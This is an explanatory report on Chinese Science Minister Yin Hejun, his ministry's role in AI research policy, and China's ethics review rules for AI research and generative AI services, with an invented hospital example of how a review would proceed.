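# Yin Hejun on AI development, research ethics and international cooperation

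## Who is Yin Hejun, and what does his ministry control in AI policy?

Yin Hejun (阴和俊, born 1963) is China's Minister of Science and Technology and the ministry's Communist Party secretary. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans national research programmes and oversees research ethics and integrity. In AI, Yin is therefore responsible for what the state asks scientists to work on and the rules they work under. Other bodies regulate chatbots, steer industry and negotiate with foreign governments.

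In the autumn of 2026, Yin was still minister and secretary of the ministry's Party group, its leadership committee. Liu 刘 (2026), in *科技部党组召开会议传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神*, reported that Yin chaired a meeting of the group in both roles on 30 October.

### From microwave engineering to the ministry

Yin is an engineer by training. He earned a doctorate in electromagnetic fields and microwave technology in 1995 at the Institute of Electronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. He stayed at the institute, became its director in 2001, and was later vice president of the Academy.

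In November 2015 he moved into government as vice minister of science and technology. From April 2017 he was a vice mayor of Beijing, and he also ran the Party committee of the body that manages Zhongguancun, the city's technology district. In October 2018 he became deputy Party secretary of Tianjin, a port city of provincial rank. He returned to the Academy as vice president in late 2020, this time with the rank of minister.

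By 2023 Yin had managed research as head of an institute, as a national official and as the city leader responsible for a cluster of technology companies. None of these jobs was specifically about AI. He replaced Wang Zhigang as the ministry's Party secretary on 7 October 2023 and as minister on 24 October. For the seventeen days in between, Yin led the Party group while Wang was still minister, which matters for dating at least one of the ministry's best-known documents.

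### What the 2023 reform took away

Yin inherited a ministry that the leadership was still rebuilding. On 7 March 2023 Xiao Jie, secretary-general of the State Council (China's cabinet), presented the reform to the national legislature. The official reason he gave in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明* (Xiao 肖, 2023) was international competition in technology and "containment and suppression" from outside. Xiao argued that China had to concentrate its scientific forces on key technologies, and that this required putting the leadership of science in order.

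The Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the full plan nine days later, as *中共中央 国务院印发《党和国家机构改革方案》* (2023). The plan set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body above the ministry. The commission deliberates on national science strategy, decides the state's strategic research tasks and major projects, and plans the system of national laboratories. The restructured ministry as a whole serves as the commission's staff office.

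Several functions left the ministry altogether:

- Policy for high-tech industry, along with guidance of the high-tech parks, went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- Rural science went to the agriculture ministry.
- Planning for science in fields such as health and the environment went to the ministries for those fields and to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning body.
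- Recruitment of foreign experts went to the ministry for human resources.

MOST also gave up several of the agencies that had run research projects for it. It kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories, the national major projects, technology transfer, research integrity, international scientific cooperation and the state science prizes. It still manages the National Natural Science Foundation, which makes grants to researchers.

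The transfers were still going on when Yin arrived. On 13 October 2023, six days after he became Party secretary, the Party and government released details of what the receiving ministries would take over, according to Trivium China's consultancy newsletter *MoSTly done* (2023).

Outside analysts disagree about whether all this left MOST weaker. The Diplomat (2023) wrote that the ministry had lost strategic planning to the commission and would be "relegated" to administering it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also described a weakened ministry in its introduction to *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, its English translation of the plan. Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* instead predicted a "leaner but more powerful" institution. Asia Times (2023) wrote that MOST has much less power to hand out resources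 but probably has more influence over the system as a whole because, as the commission's permanent office, it now gives guidance to other ministries.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as power. The ministry plainly lost money and programmes to administer. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), written with more than a year's hindsight, describes a ministry that shed project management and concentrates on high-level strategy. Whether that is a promotion depends on how much the commission relies on the people who prepare its papers, and outsiders can see very little of that. The chain of command is clearer. Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023) explains that the commission reports to the Politburo, has jurisdiction over MOST and has been the highest authority on science policy since March 2023. Yin can prepare and carry out a national AI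 research strategy, but he does not have final authority over it.

### Who decides what on AI

China has no single AI ministry. MOST came closest to that role in 2017, when the State Council put the office for carrying out its New Generation AI Development Plan inside the ministry. Since then AI has grown well beyond research, and other bodies have taken charge of large parts of it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the lead agency for AI services offered to the public. A company launching a chatbot for Chinese users deals mainly with this regulator, which handles security assessments and the registration of algorithms. The industry ministry oversees the AI industry, including technical standards and the use of AI in manufacturing, and the 2023 reform gave it more authority.

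The planning commission coordinates "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services, under a State Council opinion from August 2025. It also supervises the National Data Bureau, which the 2023 reform also created. Politicians above ministerial rank promote AI Plus too. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing called for expanding it in industry, with more specialised models and AI agents, on a tour of Zhejiang province in June 2026.

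The foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy, including work at the United Nations and on the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of principles. MOST has a narrower international role in scientific cooperation, though this can still bring Yin into prominent meetings. He led the Chinese delegation to the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in the United States on 31 August and 1 September 2026, according to Eastmoney 东方财富网's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, chaired the meeting, whose theme was innovation in AI and emerging technologies.

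MOST's role in AI policy centres on research and research ethics. If a university team wants to build a medical chatbot, MOST's programmes may shape the research, and its rules determine whether an ethics committee must approve the work before it starts. Once the team wants to offer the chatbot to the public, the internet regulator becomes the main authority, and health officials also have a role in overseeing its medical use.

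The ministry shares control even on ethics. The 2023 plan turned the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee from a coordinating body of the State Council into an expert body under the new Party commission. The plan's open-ended list of functions that MOST keeps includes research integrity but does not name ethics. MOST still led the drafting of the national ethics review rules six months later.

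The table lists the main AI-related documents linked to MOST in the years around the change of minister. The 2017 plan came before both men's terms, when Wan Gang was minister.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2019 | Governance Principles for New Generation AI | Expert committee set up under MOST's lead | Wang |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | The same expert committee | Wang |
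| 29 July 2022 | Guiding opinions on new uses ("scenarios") for AI | MOST and five other ministries | Wang |
| March 2023 | Launch of the AI for Science programme, which funds the use of AI in research | MOST and the Natural Science Foundation | Wang |
| 10 July 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration with six other bodies, MOST among them | Wang |
| 7 September 2023 (public on 8 October) | Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (trial) | MOST and nine other bodies | Wang |
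| 21 December 2023 | Guidelines for responsible research conduct, which cover generative AI | MOST's supervision department | Yin |
| February 2024 | Ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research | AI subcommittee of the national ethics committee | Yin |

Wang was still minister when the ministries signed the ethics review measures and when the measures became public a month later. They are the easiest to misattribute to Yin because they came out the day after he took over the Party group. His role has been to apply them. Attributing the generative AI measures also requires care, because MOST is one of seven signatories and the internet regulator took the lead.

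### The official vocabulary

Three terms turn up in nearly everything Yin says about AI, and all three come from above his ministry.

China's *Five-Year Plans* have set national goals and priorities for economic and social development since the 1950s. Ministries follow each one with more detailed plans for their own fields. The 15th plan runs from 2026 to 2030. When Yin lists research priorities, he is usually explaining how MOST will carry out its share of this plan.

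*Technological self-reliance* means being able to develop and make key technologies in China without depending on foreign suppliers. It does not rule out foreign cooperation, which Yin regularly praises. It responds to the worry Xiao raised with the legislature in 2023 that other countries could cut China off. A substantial rise in self-reliance is one of the main goals of the 15th plan, according to *科技部：重点做好6方面工作 推动科技强国建设不断迈上新台阶* (2026), a state television report published on Eastmoney 东方财富网.

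*New quality productive forces* is the leadership's term for growth that comes from advanced technology and innovation instead of from more labour and capital. An example would be a factory that increases output by redesigning production around robots and AI instead of hiring a second shift. Xi Jinping introduced the term in September 2023, shortly before Yin's appointment.

The same Eastmoney page describes self-reliance and new quality productive forces together as the main thread of MOST's work for the plan period. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of Yin's superiors and a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, used both terms too in a speech to academicians on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). He also called for AI to empower research and guide a "paradigm shift" in it. Yin echoed this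 on 29 September, less than three months later, when he called for faster use of AI in science to lead a shift in how scientists work, as Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) reports.

### How to read a minister's speech

Officials ordinarily draft a Chinese minister's speeches from approved language, and the minister delivers them in the ministry's name. The drafting is not public, but the published texts contain traces of it.

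Two of Yin's 2026 speeches appear to draw on shared drafting material. In June he spoke to a domestic audience in Beijing about science and economic development. In September he published his speech to an international audience at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, an annual science policy conference in Shanghai, as *把握科技革命机遇 深化科技开放合作 携手践行全球科技共同体使命* (Yin 阴, 2026). Both texts cite scientific ties with more than 160 countries and regions, 120 intergovernmental agreements, and membership of over 200 international organisations and mechanisms, though a careful ministry would want shared material for such statistics anyway. Both also use nearly the same phrase about AI, robots and innovative drugs developing at speed.

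*建设科技强国 支撑高质量发展* (Zhao 赵, 2026) presents Yin's June talk to newspaper readers as an interview with a *People's Daily* reporter. The answers read like conversation but are not spontaneous. An editor's note explains that the text is an abridgement of his formal talk, rearranged as questions and answers. The Party's Central Propaganda Department was one of the organisers of the lecture series.

The Pujiang speech opens with statements by Xi, which Yin describes as the fundamental guidance for the work ahead. At a meeting on science publicity in June 2026, reported in China.com.cn 中国网's *构建科技大宣传格局 讲好中国科技创新故事”座谈会召开* (2026), Yin called explaining Xi's statements on science an important political task and asked journalists to help bring scientists' thinking into line with the Party centre's decisions. Since he asks this of others, he is unlikely to use his own speeches to try out personal ideas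 about AI.

Yin may well believe what he says in his speeches, but the speeches can't establish whether he does. They are better evidence of policy, because they show what the ministry will commit to in public, which topics it puts first, and when it adopts or drops a phrase. Evidence of his personal views would have to come from less scripted remarks, or from passages where he departs from the wording his superiors and colleagues share.

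## What does Yin want AI to do for China's science and economy?

Yin wants AI to make Chinese industry more productive and to help Chinese scientists make discoveries faster. In his view, both goals require China to do more basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind, and to develop more of its own key technologies, such as advanced chips. His plans therefore involve both using AI as a tool and developing it as one of those technologies.

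### Where Yin has made his case

Beijing Daily's *Ding Xuexiang and Yin Li Address the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists Yin Hejun, who previously held a post in Zhongguancun, only as an attendee at the 25 March opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing's annual international science and technology forum. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the address, and the Yin in the headline is Yin Li, Beijing's Party secretary. The newspaper's summary of Ding's address covers self-reliance, regional science centres and international cooperation, but not AI.

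MOST hosted a session on AI in industry two days later. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Facilitates Industrial Transformation* (2026) quotes Yin Dawei of the technology company Baidu on the move from large models to agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. The organisers also launched a national platform to match organisations that have a possible use for AI with companies that can supply it. The ministry evidently wants AI in commercial use, but the article doesn't give Yin Hejun's own reasoning.

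At a press conference on 18 September 2025, Yin reviewed the five-year plan then ending and presented AI as a new source of growth. On 24 October, the day after the Party's Central Committee finished its meeting on the next plan, he promised work on "new model algorithms and high-end AI chips", wider use of AI, and better laws and ethical guidelines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech minister outlines innovation plans for 2026-2030 period* (2025). Li Menghan (2025), in *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*, quotes him calling AI Plus "a new engine for economic growth".

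Yin repeated parts of this to reporters at the legislature's annual session in March 2026. He named AI and quantum technology as fields for major research projects and promised to remove bottlenecks, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). The same report's figures on AI in factories come from the industry minister, Li Lecheng.

Yin described his aims for AI most fully in a talk in Beijing on 25 June 2026. Xinhua reported an audience of about 730, including Party, government and military officials, employees of state companies, and university staff and students.

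### From research to growth

In Zhao's *People's Daily* version of the June talk, Yin gives an economic reason for this. He argues that China needs new quality productive forces to keep raising productivity as it moves from middle income towards high income.

The research has to come first, and Yin wants two kinds of it. Research "from 0 to 1" produces something original, as when a laboratory discovers a new class of material. Research "from 1 to 0" starts with a technology that China needs and works backwards to the science that researchers don't yet understand. For example, a laboratory might start from a chip-making machine China can't build and identify the gaps in its knowledge of optics.

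The next step is to turn this knowledge into core technologies. At a press conference on 29 September 2026, Yin said the ministry would continue existing national projects, choose new ones with a 2035 horizon and launch programmes for the 15th Five-Year Plan. The business outlet Yicai 第一财经 reported that he wanted to clear every blockage in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and high-end instruments. He grouped AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, where the aim is to take the lead. Chips and AI are hard to separate in practice, though, since training and running large models takes a lot of advanced chips.

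Industry then has to use the results. Yin wants AI to upgrade existing factories as well as create new businesses, and in June he pointed to the more than two million industrial robots already installed in China. According to Xinhua's *加快高水平科技自立自强* (2026), his vice minister Zhang Guangjun said at the September press conference that research should start from industry's needs, ending the habit of producing a result first and looking for a use afterwards.

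The last step, from using AI to national growth, rests largely on an analogy with three export industries. In June Yin said China exported nearly 1.3 trillion yuan of electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar products in 2025. He then said AI, robots and innovative drugs might become new pillar industries, using a media nickname that presents them as successors to those three.

Electric cars show that China can turn a technology into a very large industry. But cars are exported and sold directly, while much of the value of AI would appear inside other companies as lower costs or better products. The Chinese models that Yin praises are also often free to download, which helps them spread but makes it harder for their developers to earn what a carmaker earns. Yin's June talk doesn't estimate how much AI has added to productivity, the figure most important to his argument.

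### The shortage of basic research

Yin is most candid about the first step. In September 2026 he published *以更大力度更实举措加强基础研究* (2026), an article on strengthening basic research, in the Party journal *Qiushi*. He wrote that China has the world's largest basic research workforce and publishes the most papers, but that too few of its scientists open up new fields. He also compared China with richer scientific powers:

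| Measure | China | Yin's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research as a share of all R&D spending | 7.08% (2025) | 15–20% in leading scientific nations |
| Basic researchers as a share of all R&D staff | About 8% | 15–25% in developed Western countries |
| Companies' share of basic research funding | Under 10% | About 35% in the US and 45% in Japan |

If total R&D spending stayed the same, China would have to more than double its basic research budget to reach even 15% of the total. Yin blames short competitive grants for discouraging long projects, and says most leading companies spend their research money on improving existing products.

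A scheme in Beijing shows the alternative he has in mind, although it is not specific to AI. According to People's Daily 人民日报 (2026), the charitable foundation of the electronics company Xiaomi gave 500 million yuan in July 2022 to a joint fund with the city's natural science foundation, which added 50 million. Teams compete to work on research problems that the fund sets. A chemical engineering team at Tsinghua University won long-term support and, after more than three years, worked out how a type of chemical bond involving lithium affects the way ions behave in a battery's solvent. Battery makers need this sort of knowledge, but a single company might not pay for it because its competitors could use it too.

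Beijing's joint funds have attracted over 700 million yuan from outside sources, which is still small compared with national spending on basic research. Science and Technology Daily's *A Strong Country in Sci-tech Construction Enters Fast Lane* (2026) puts that spending at 277.8 billion yuan in 2025 alone, about 400 times as much.

Yin's article is candid, but it adds numbers and examples to criticisms that the leadership had already approved. Xi Jinping had held a meeting on basic research in Shanghai on 30 April. An editorial in the same issue of *Qiushi*, *基础研究为何重要、怎样加强* (2026), lists the main areas of Xi's speech there as planning, talent, support and international cooperation. Four of Yin's five headings match these areas, and the fifth deals with research culture. In July Xi had also publicly admitted to weak original innovation in some fields and inefficient science spending, in a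 speech printed by Hubei Daily 湖北日报 (2026).

He also complained that researchers chase fashionable topics and that promising students turn too early to popular applied fields. He did not name AI, but it is an obvious example. The ministry may be adding to the problem, since Yin told reporters two weeks later that it was helping to set up national colleges in priority fields such as AI.

### AI for Science

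Only a small part of the *Qiushi* article is about AI. Yin writes that AI-assisted gene editing is shortening the path from basic research to medicines, chemicals and energy. He also calls for better computing and data infrastructure and more uses of AI in research. The editorial makes the stronger claim that AI is reshaping how scientists do basic research at an unprecedented depth.

AI for Science, the programme behind these sentences, began in March 2023, before Yin's term. MOST and the National Natural Science Foundation tied it to central problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy. Its main areas of application were drug development, gene research, breeding and new materials. The ministry also promised specialised research platforms, a public computing platform and wider access to scientific data.

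AI can help scientists choose which experiments to run, but this requires good data and computing power. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 candidate materials for a battery and can test only fifty a month. A model trained on earlier experiments predicts which candidates are most promising. The chemist tests those and adds the results, including failures, to the training data, which should improve the next predictions. Without good records of past experiments, there is little to train the model on, and without computing power, researchers can't train it or run the simulations that fill gaps in the data.

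In his newest commitment, on 29 September, Yin went further and named "intelligent scientist systems" as a basic research task, alongside synthetic biology, controlled nuclear fusion and the "materials genome", Liu reported in *Science and Technology Daily*. Yin did not define the term in the reported remarks. It presumably means systems that run more of the research cycle themselves, by proposing hypotheses, planning experiments, operating laboratory equipment and interpreting results. In the example above, the chemist would set the goal and check the findings instead of choosing every test.

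The AI for Science Institute in Beijing is already building parts of such a system. E Weinan, who chairs its academic committee, described them at a congress in August 2026. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026) describes the infrastructure as a combination of software that extracts knowledge from the literature, large-scale simulation, and automated experiments whose results feed back into the next round. E said the core modules were developed in-house and are "fully under domestic control". He expects automated laboratories to achieve engineering breakthroughs between late 2026 and 2027, though he is forecasting his own institute's work.

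Yin is less confident about having the right people. Few researchers know both AI and a basic science well, and he said that AI specialists lead many projects where scientists in the field should be setting the questions. More computing power would not fix this. The shortage also makes his complaint about fashionable research a practical one, because a programme that trains many AI engineers but too few chemists could build excellent tools and use them on poor questions.

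### Self-reliance and foreign partners

Yin wants China to reduce its dependence on foreign technology by developing substitutes at home, while opening up further to work with foreign scientists. In *Qiushi* he admits that some advanced reagents, specialised instruments and core scientific software still come largely from abroad. He also accuses "individual countries" of increasingly restricting cooperation in basic research.

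Yin reconciles international cooperation with self-reliance by treating cooperation as a way to build China's own capacity. He wants Chinese scientists to join international projects, lead more of them and attract foreign talent, which he expects to strengthen the country's ability to innovate. He also tends to recommend cooperation and self-reliance for different subjects. He proposes joint research on climate, energy, the environment and health, but lists chips, machine tools and instruments among the technologies China must master itself.

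This is a coherent policy, and other governments also separate shared problems from strategic technologies. It works less well for research tools, because a climate scientist and a chip designer may both need imported software or instruments, and an export restriction aimed at one can hurt the other. China therefore has good reason to want substitutes, but its open plan to replace foreign instruments gives their makers less reason to share their best technology.

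Scientific publishing raises a similar difficulty. Yin wants more international peer review and more Chinese scientists in leading international bodies. His vice minister Long Teng said at the September press conference that the ministry would encourage researchers to publish more of their results in Chinese journals. Good Chinese journals could attract foreign readers and reviewers, but pressure to publish at home could cut researchers off from the foreign colleagues Yin wants them to work with.

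Open AI models bring the two aims closest together because Chinese companies develop them at home and foreigners can download and adapt them. In June Yin named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as leading models and praised the open ecosystem around them. Such models give China users and influence abroad without making its developers dependent on a foreign model, though the developers still depend on advanced chips.

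### Do the figures hold up?

In June, Yin put total R&D spending for 2025 at 3.93 trillion yuan, and in September at more than 3.92 trillion. The two figures probably differ only in rounding, because if basic research received 277.8 billion yuan and this was 7.08% of the total, then the total was between 3.92 and 3.93 trillion. All these numbers come from Chinese official statistics, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

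Yin said in September that this spending, 2.8% of GDP, had for the first time put China above the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The comparison does not show how well China spends the money, which was one of Xi's complaints in July.

The source of the innovation ranking is less clear. Beijing News 新京报 reported from the September press conference that China had risen to ninth in the world in overall innovation capability, but did not say who compiled the ranking. In June Yin had cited tenth place in the 2025 Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, publishes. The ninth place may come from a different ranking. At both press conferences in 2025 he said that China had been tenth in 2024, but the UN agency's index ranked it eleventh that year. The likelier source is the National Innovation Index, which a research institute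 under MOST compiles, so the ministry may be citing its own institute's assessment of China's progress.

Yin's early claims about AI are harder to test. Li Hongyang's *High-tech drives nation's innovation capabilities* (2025) quoted him as telling a press conference on 18 September 2025 that China had several world-class general-purpose models, "some with accuracy rates exceeding 95 percent". Li does not say what the models were accurate at. The percentage means very little without a named test, because a model could score 95% on school arithmetic and far lower on medical diagnosis. Xinhua's report on the same press conference, *China continues to boost high-quality development through sci-tech innovation* (2025), omitted the percentage and said only that the models had reached an "internationally advanced level".

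Both reports include his figure of more than 100 AI application scenarios, which are particular settings where organisations use AI. China Daily calls them exemplary, so they are presumably demonstrations for others to copy, but their number doesn't indicate how widely AI will be adopted. Li Lecheng's figure from March 2026 is more informative: over 30% of China's larger industrial companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025. However, this is an official count, and it may treat a company with one inspection camera the same as one that has automated a whole plant.

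Yin's language about Chinese models has grown stronger. He called them "internationally advanced" in September 2025 and "internationally leading", a higher grade in Chinese technology appraisals, in June 2026. By 29 September he was saying that China's open-source models lead the world. That claim is fair, since the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, but the strongest models overall are American and closed.

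Chip output doesn't show how much computing power China has for AI, because it counts a simple washing machine controller the same as a processor for training AI. Sun 孙 (2026), writing in a newspaper run by the national statistics bureau, reported that Chinese factories made 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, up 23.1% on a year earlier. Yin's priorities are a better guide. On 29 September he claimed new breakthroughs in chips but kept integrated circuits on the list of fields where China still has blockages to clear.

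## What ethics rules has his ministry set for AI research and AI tools?

MOST's main ethics rules, which Yin inherited, are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial). They took effect on 1 December 2023 and require a committee to approve ethically risky research before it starts. Two narrower texts from 2023 cover AI services for the public and scientists' use of generative AI. In 2026, however, a separate set of rules gave the industry ministry the lead on AI ethics.

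### Who needs an ethics committee

Chinese ethics review long concentrated on medicine and the life sciences. According to an October 2023 note on the Measures by the law firm Han Kun, earlier national documents on science ethics were mostly general guidance, with few provisions that an institution could apply. The Measures set out a review procedure for every field of research.

The Measures require review for projects that involve human participants or laboratory animals. Using people's personal data counts as involving them, so a team that trains a model on hospital records needs approval. Other projects need review if they could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

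Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own work. An institution active in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches "ethically sensitive" areas. An institution with no committee, or with one that isn't able to do the review, must commission another institution's committee in writing.

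The Measures don't define "ethically sensitive", so it is hard for a company to know whether it needs a committee. In the headline of its note, Han Kun warned companies only that they "may" need one. Officials leave the detail to provinces, ministries and scientific societies, which can all write more specific rules. Chongqing did so in December 2024, with guidance that extends review to activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI. These categories come from the 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation AI and are clearer than "sensitive", but they are so broad that they reach well beyond research.

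### How a committee decides

A committee needs at least seven members. They must include scientists from relevant fields, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, both men and women, and at least one person from outside the institution. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

The project leader's application must include a research plan, an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. It also covers the team's qualifications, funding and conflicts of interest, the sources of its data, and the consent forms participants will sign. The team must promise in writing to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

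For AI projects, the committee checks that the team handles data legally and that its algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It also weighs the project's risks against its benefits. The Measures set no error rate or test score for any of this, so the members rely largely on their own judgement.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
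| Ordinary | Most projects | At least five committee members, with two-thirds of those present in favour | 30 days |
| Simplified | Minimal risk, small changes to an approved plan, or routine follow-up | Two or more members chosen by the chair | None of its own |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with a specialist in the field present | 72 hours, including any expert re-review |
| Expert re-review | Listed high-risk projects, after the committee's first approval | At least five outside experts, with two-thirds of the whole panel in favour | 30 days |

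In the ordinary procedure the committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. The applicant can appeal in writing. After approval the committee checks on the project at least once a year, and it can suspend or end the work.

The simplified procedure saves time but requires a judgement about which projects qualify. The Measures define minimal risk as the ordinary risk of daily life or of a health check, which is easier to apply to a blood test than to a recommendation algorithm. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or want to reject the project, it goes to a full meeting. Hu Benze, who works in the ethics office of a Tianjin hospital, and colleagues argue in *简易伦理审查程序在实践中的困境分析* (2025) that the simplified procedure can make research more efficient without lowering standards, though it demands good judgement from the committee.

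A more basic criticism is that institutions review themselves. Most committee members can be employees of the institution whose project is under review. In a meeting of seven, five votes are enough for approval, so a single outside member can't block a project. The Measures address this with rules on conflicts of interest and a requirement that institutions protect the committee's independence. Science and Technology Daily (2023), the ministry's newspaper, presents self-review as each institution taking responsibility for its own research.

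Independence is also of limited use if the members don't understand the project. Zhang 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes the medical ethicist Liu Junrong, who says the quality of review varies widely between institutions. Liu recommends putting specialists in the relevant field on the committee, or at least hiring them as independent consultants. The Measures already allow consultants, who advise but don't vote.

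### When outside experts must look again

Expert re-review is the Measures' strongest answer to the problem of self-review. It applies to a list of seven kinds of research. Four are biological or medical, such as putting human stem cells into animal embryos and raising the animals. The other three cover AI:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
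- algorithms, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where there are risks to safety or health

After an institution's ethics committee approves a listed project, the institution applies to the provincial authority or the ministry responsible for its sector for a second review. That authority or ministry assembles a panel, which can't include anyone from the committee. The panel examines whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's conclusion. An institution can skip the second review if another regulator has to approve the work and makes ethics a condition of approval.

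Legal scholars have welcomed the arrangement. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), a commentary on the Measures, highlights the list and the expert panels as a new way to handle research with greater ethical risks.

### An invented hospital project

Suppose a hospital wants to build an AI system that adjusts sedative doses in intensive care without waiting for a doctor, and the team applies in 2024, under the 2023 Measures alone.

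The team applies to the hospital's committee on 1 March. Its application includes the trial plan, the source of the patient records, consent forms and instructions for nurses to follow if the system fails. Six of the committee's nine members attend the meeting, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a member from outside the hospital. They need four votes for any decision. They find that doctors can't easily stop the system, so they ask for changes and a second review. The team adds a manual override and a maximum dose, and on 28 March the committee approves the plan by five votes to one.

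Because the system makes its own decisions and a mistake could injure a patient, the committee concludes that the project is on the list. The hospital applies to the province for re-review on 1 April. At least four of the five experts on the panel must agree, and they do. The province reports the result on 29 April, and the committee then gives the final approval the team needs to start.

The hospital then has 30 days to register the project on MOST's national platform. The committee must check on the work at least every six months, and the hospital must file a report on its listed projects by 31 March each year. If the team later wants to also treat children, it has to tell the committee, which can order a new review. A major change in the risks also requires another review by the outside experts.

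The process takes about two months, which is reasonable for a machine that sedates people. But the outside review depended on the hospital's own committee deciding that the project belonged on the list. If the committee had concluded that the system only advised doctors, work could have started on 28 March and no outsider would have examined the decision. Starting a listed project without re-review is an offence under the Measures, but the rule can be enforced only if someone notices the committee's mistake.

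### Chatbots for the public

The internet regulator, with MOST and other bodies, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply at a later stage, when a company offers a product to the public in China.

Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal data where the law requires it. They must take steps against discrimination and keep illegal content, including content that endangers state power or national unity, out of their products. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Providers must also label synthetic images and video.

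A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the regulator. China already had similar requirements for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media such as deepfakes, according to Han Kun's April 2026 overview of AI regulation.

These rules largely exempt research, since they don't cover a university or company that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can train and test a chatbot without filing its algorithm, though it may still need ethics approval. Once a service is public, MOST has only a general duty to supervise it within its own field, as do the other issuing bodies.

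### What scientists may do with generative AI

In December 2023, two months into Yin's term, MOST's supervision department issued guidelines on how researchers themselves should behave. MOST 科技部's *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）* (2023) covers everything from laboratory notebooks to peer review and deals with generative AI at several points:

- Researchers may not use it to generate grant applications directly.
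- They may use it to process text, data and images, but must guard against fabrication.
- They must label AI-generated content in their work, especially facts and opinions, and explain how they produced it.
- They may not use AI-generated references without checking them, and should not normally cite material that another author has labelled as AI-generated as if it were an original source.
- They may not list AI as a co-author, and must disclose how they used it in the methods section, an appendix or a similar place.
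- Peer reviewers need the organiser's permission to use it and must keep the material they are reviewing from leaking.

Journals have duties too. They should ask authors which software they used, in which version and when.

Most of this is sensible and easy to follow. The ban on "directly" generating an application is harder to apply. It plainly covers a scientist who asks a chatbot to write the whole proposal, and probably doesn't cover one who asks it to correct the grammar. Many applicants will do something in between, such as giving the chatbot their notes and editing the draft that comes back.

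Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reported an expert's view that research needed clearer rules on AI. The guidelines allow scientists to use AI to help carry out research if they use it "reasonably" and follow the rules, but barely explain what "reasonably" means. This will matter more if Yin gets the "intelligent scientist systems" he called for in September 2026, because a system that chooses experiments and interprets results does much of what earns a human scientist authorship.

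The guidelines are also weaker than the ethics review Measures. The ministry sent them to provincial science departments "for reference", according to its cover notice. Its explanation describes them as practical guidance that draws on standards Chinese scientists already accept and on foreign practice. They can still have consequences. Institutions are supposed to check their researchers' important papers in cycles of three to five years, and funders should turn down applicants who are serving a penalty for serious misconduct.

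### The industry ministry takes the lead

In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies began consulting on ethics rules specifically for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, organisations building AI would have to set up an ethics committee or outsource the work. CSET says the committees would confirm that a system did not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

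Ten bodies, including MOST, issued the final rules on 20 March 2026, effective immediately. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported their release on 3 April. The industry ministry's published explanation describes MOST's 2023 Measures as the general rules that the new ones build on. The 2023 Measures still apply to anything the new rules don't cover.

The new rules give committees more specific questions to ask about AI. In the invented hospital project, members would now ask how the team selected its training data, how the system handles extreme situations, and whether investigators could use its logs to trace a wrong dose. They would also check that staff could intervene, which the 2023 Measures covered only with the word "controllable". An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are good, the committee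 must decide again within seven.

Small companies can get some help from service centres, which local authorities and ministries can set up to review projects for organisations without a capable committee. A centre may also carry out expert re-review, but not for a project it has already reviewed.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the main English translation, makes the rules look slightly looser than they are by allowing a committee to grant "approval after modification". The Chinese text, available from the Institute of Physics 中科院物理所 of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, requires a new review after modification before the team can start.

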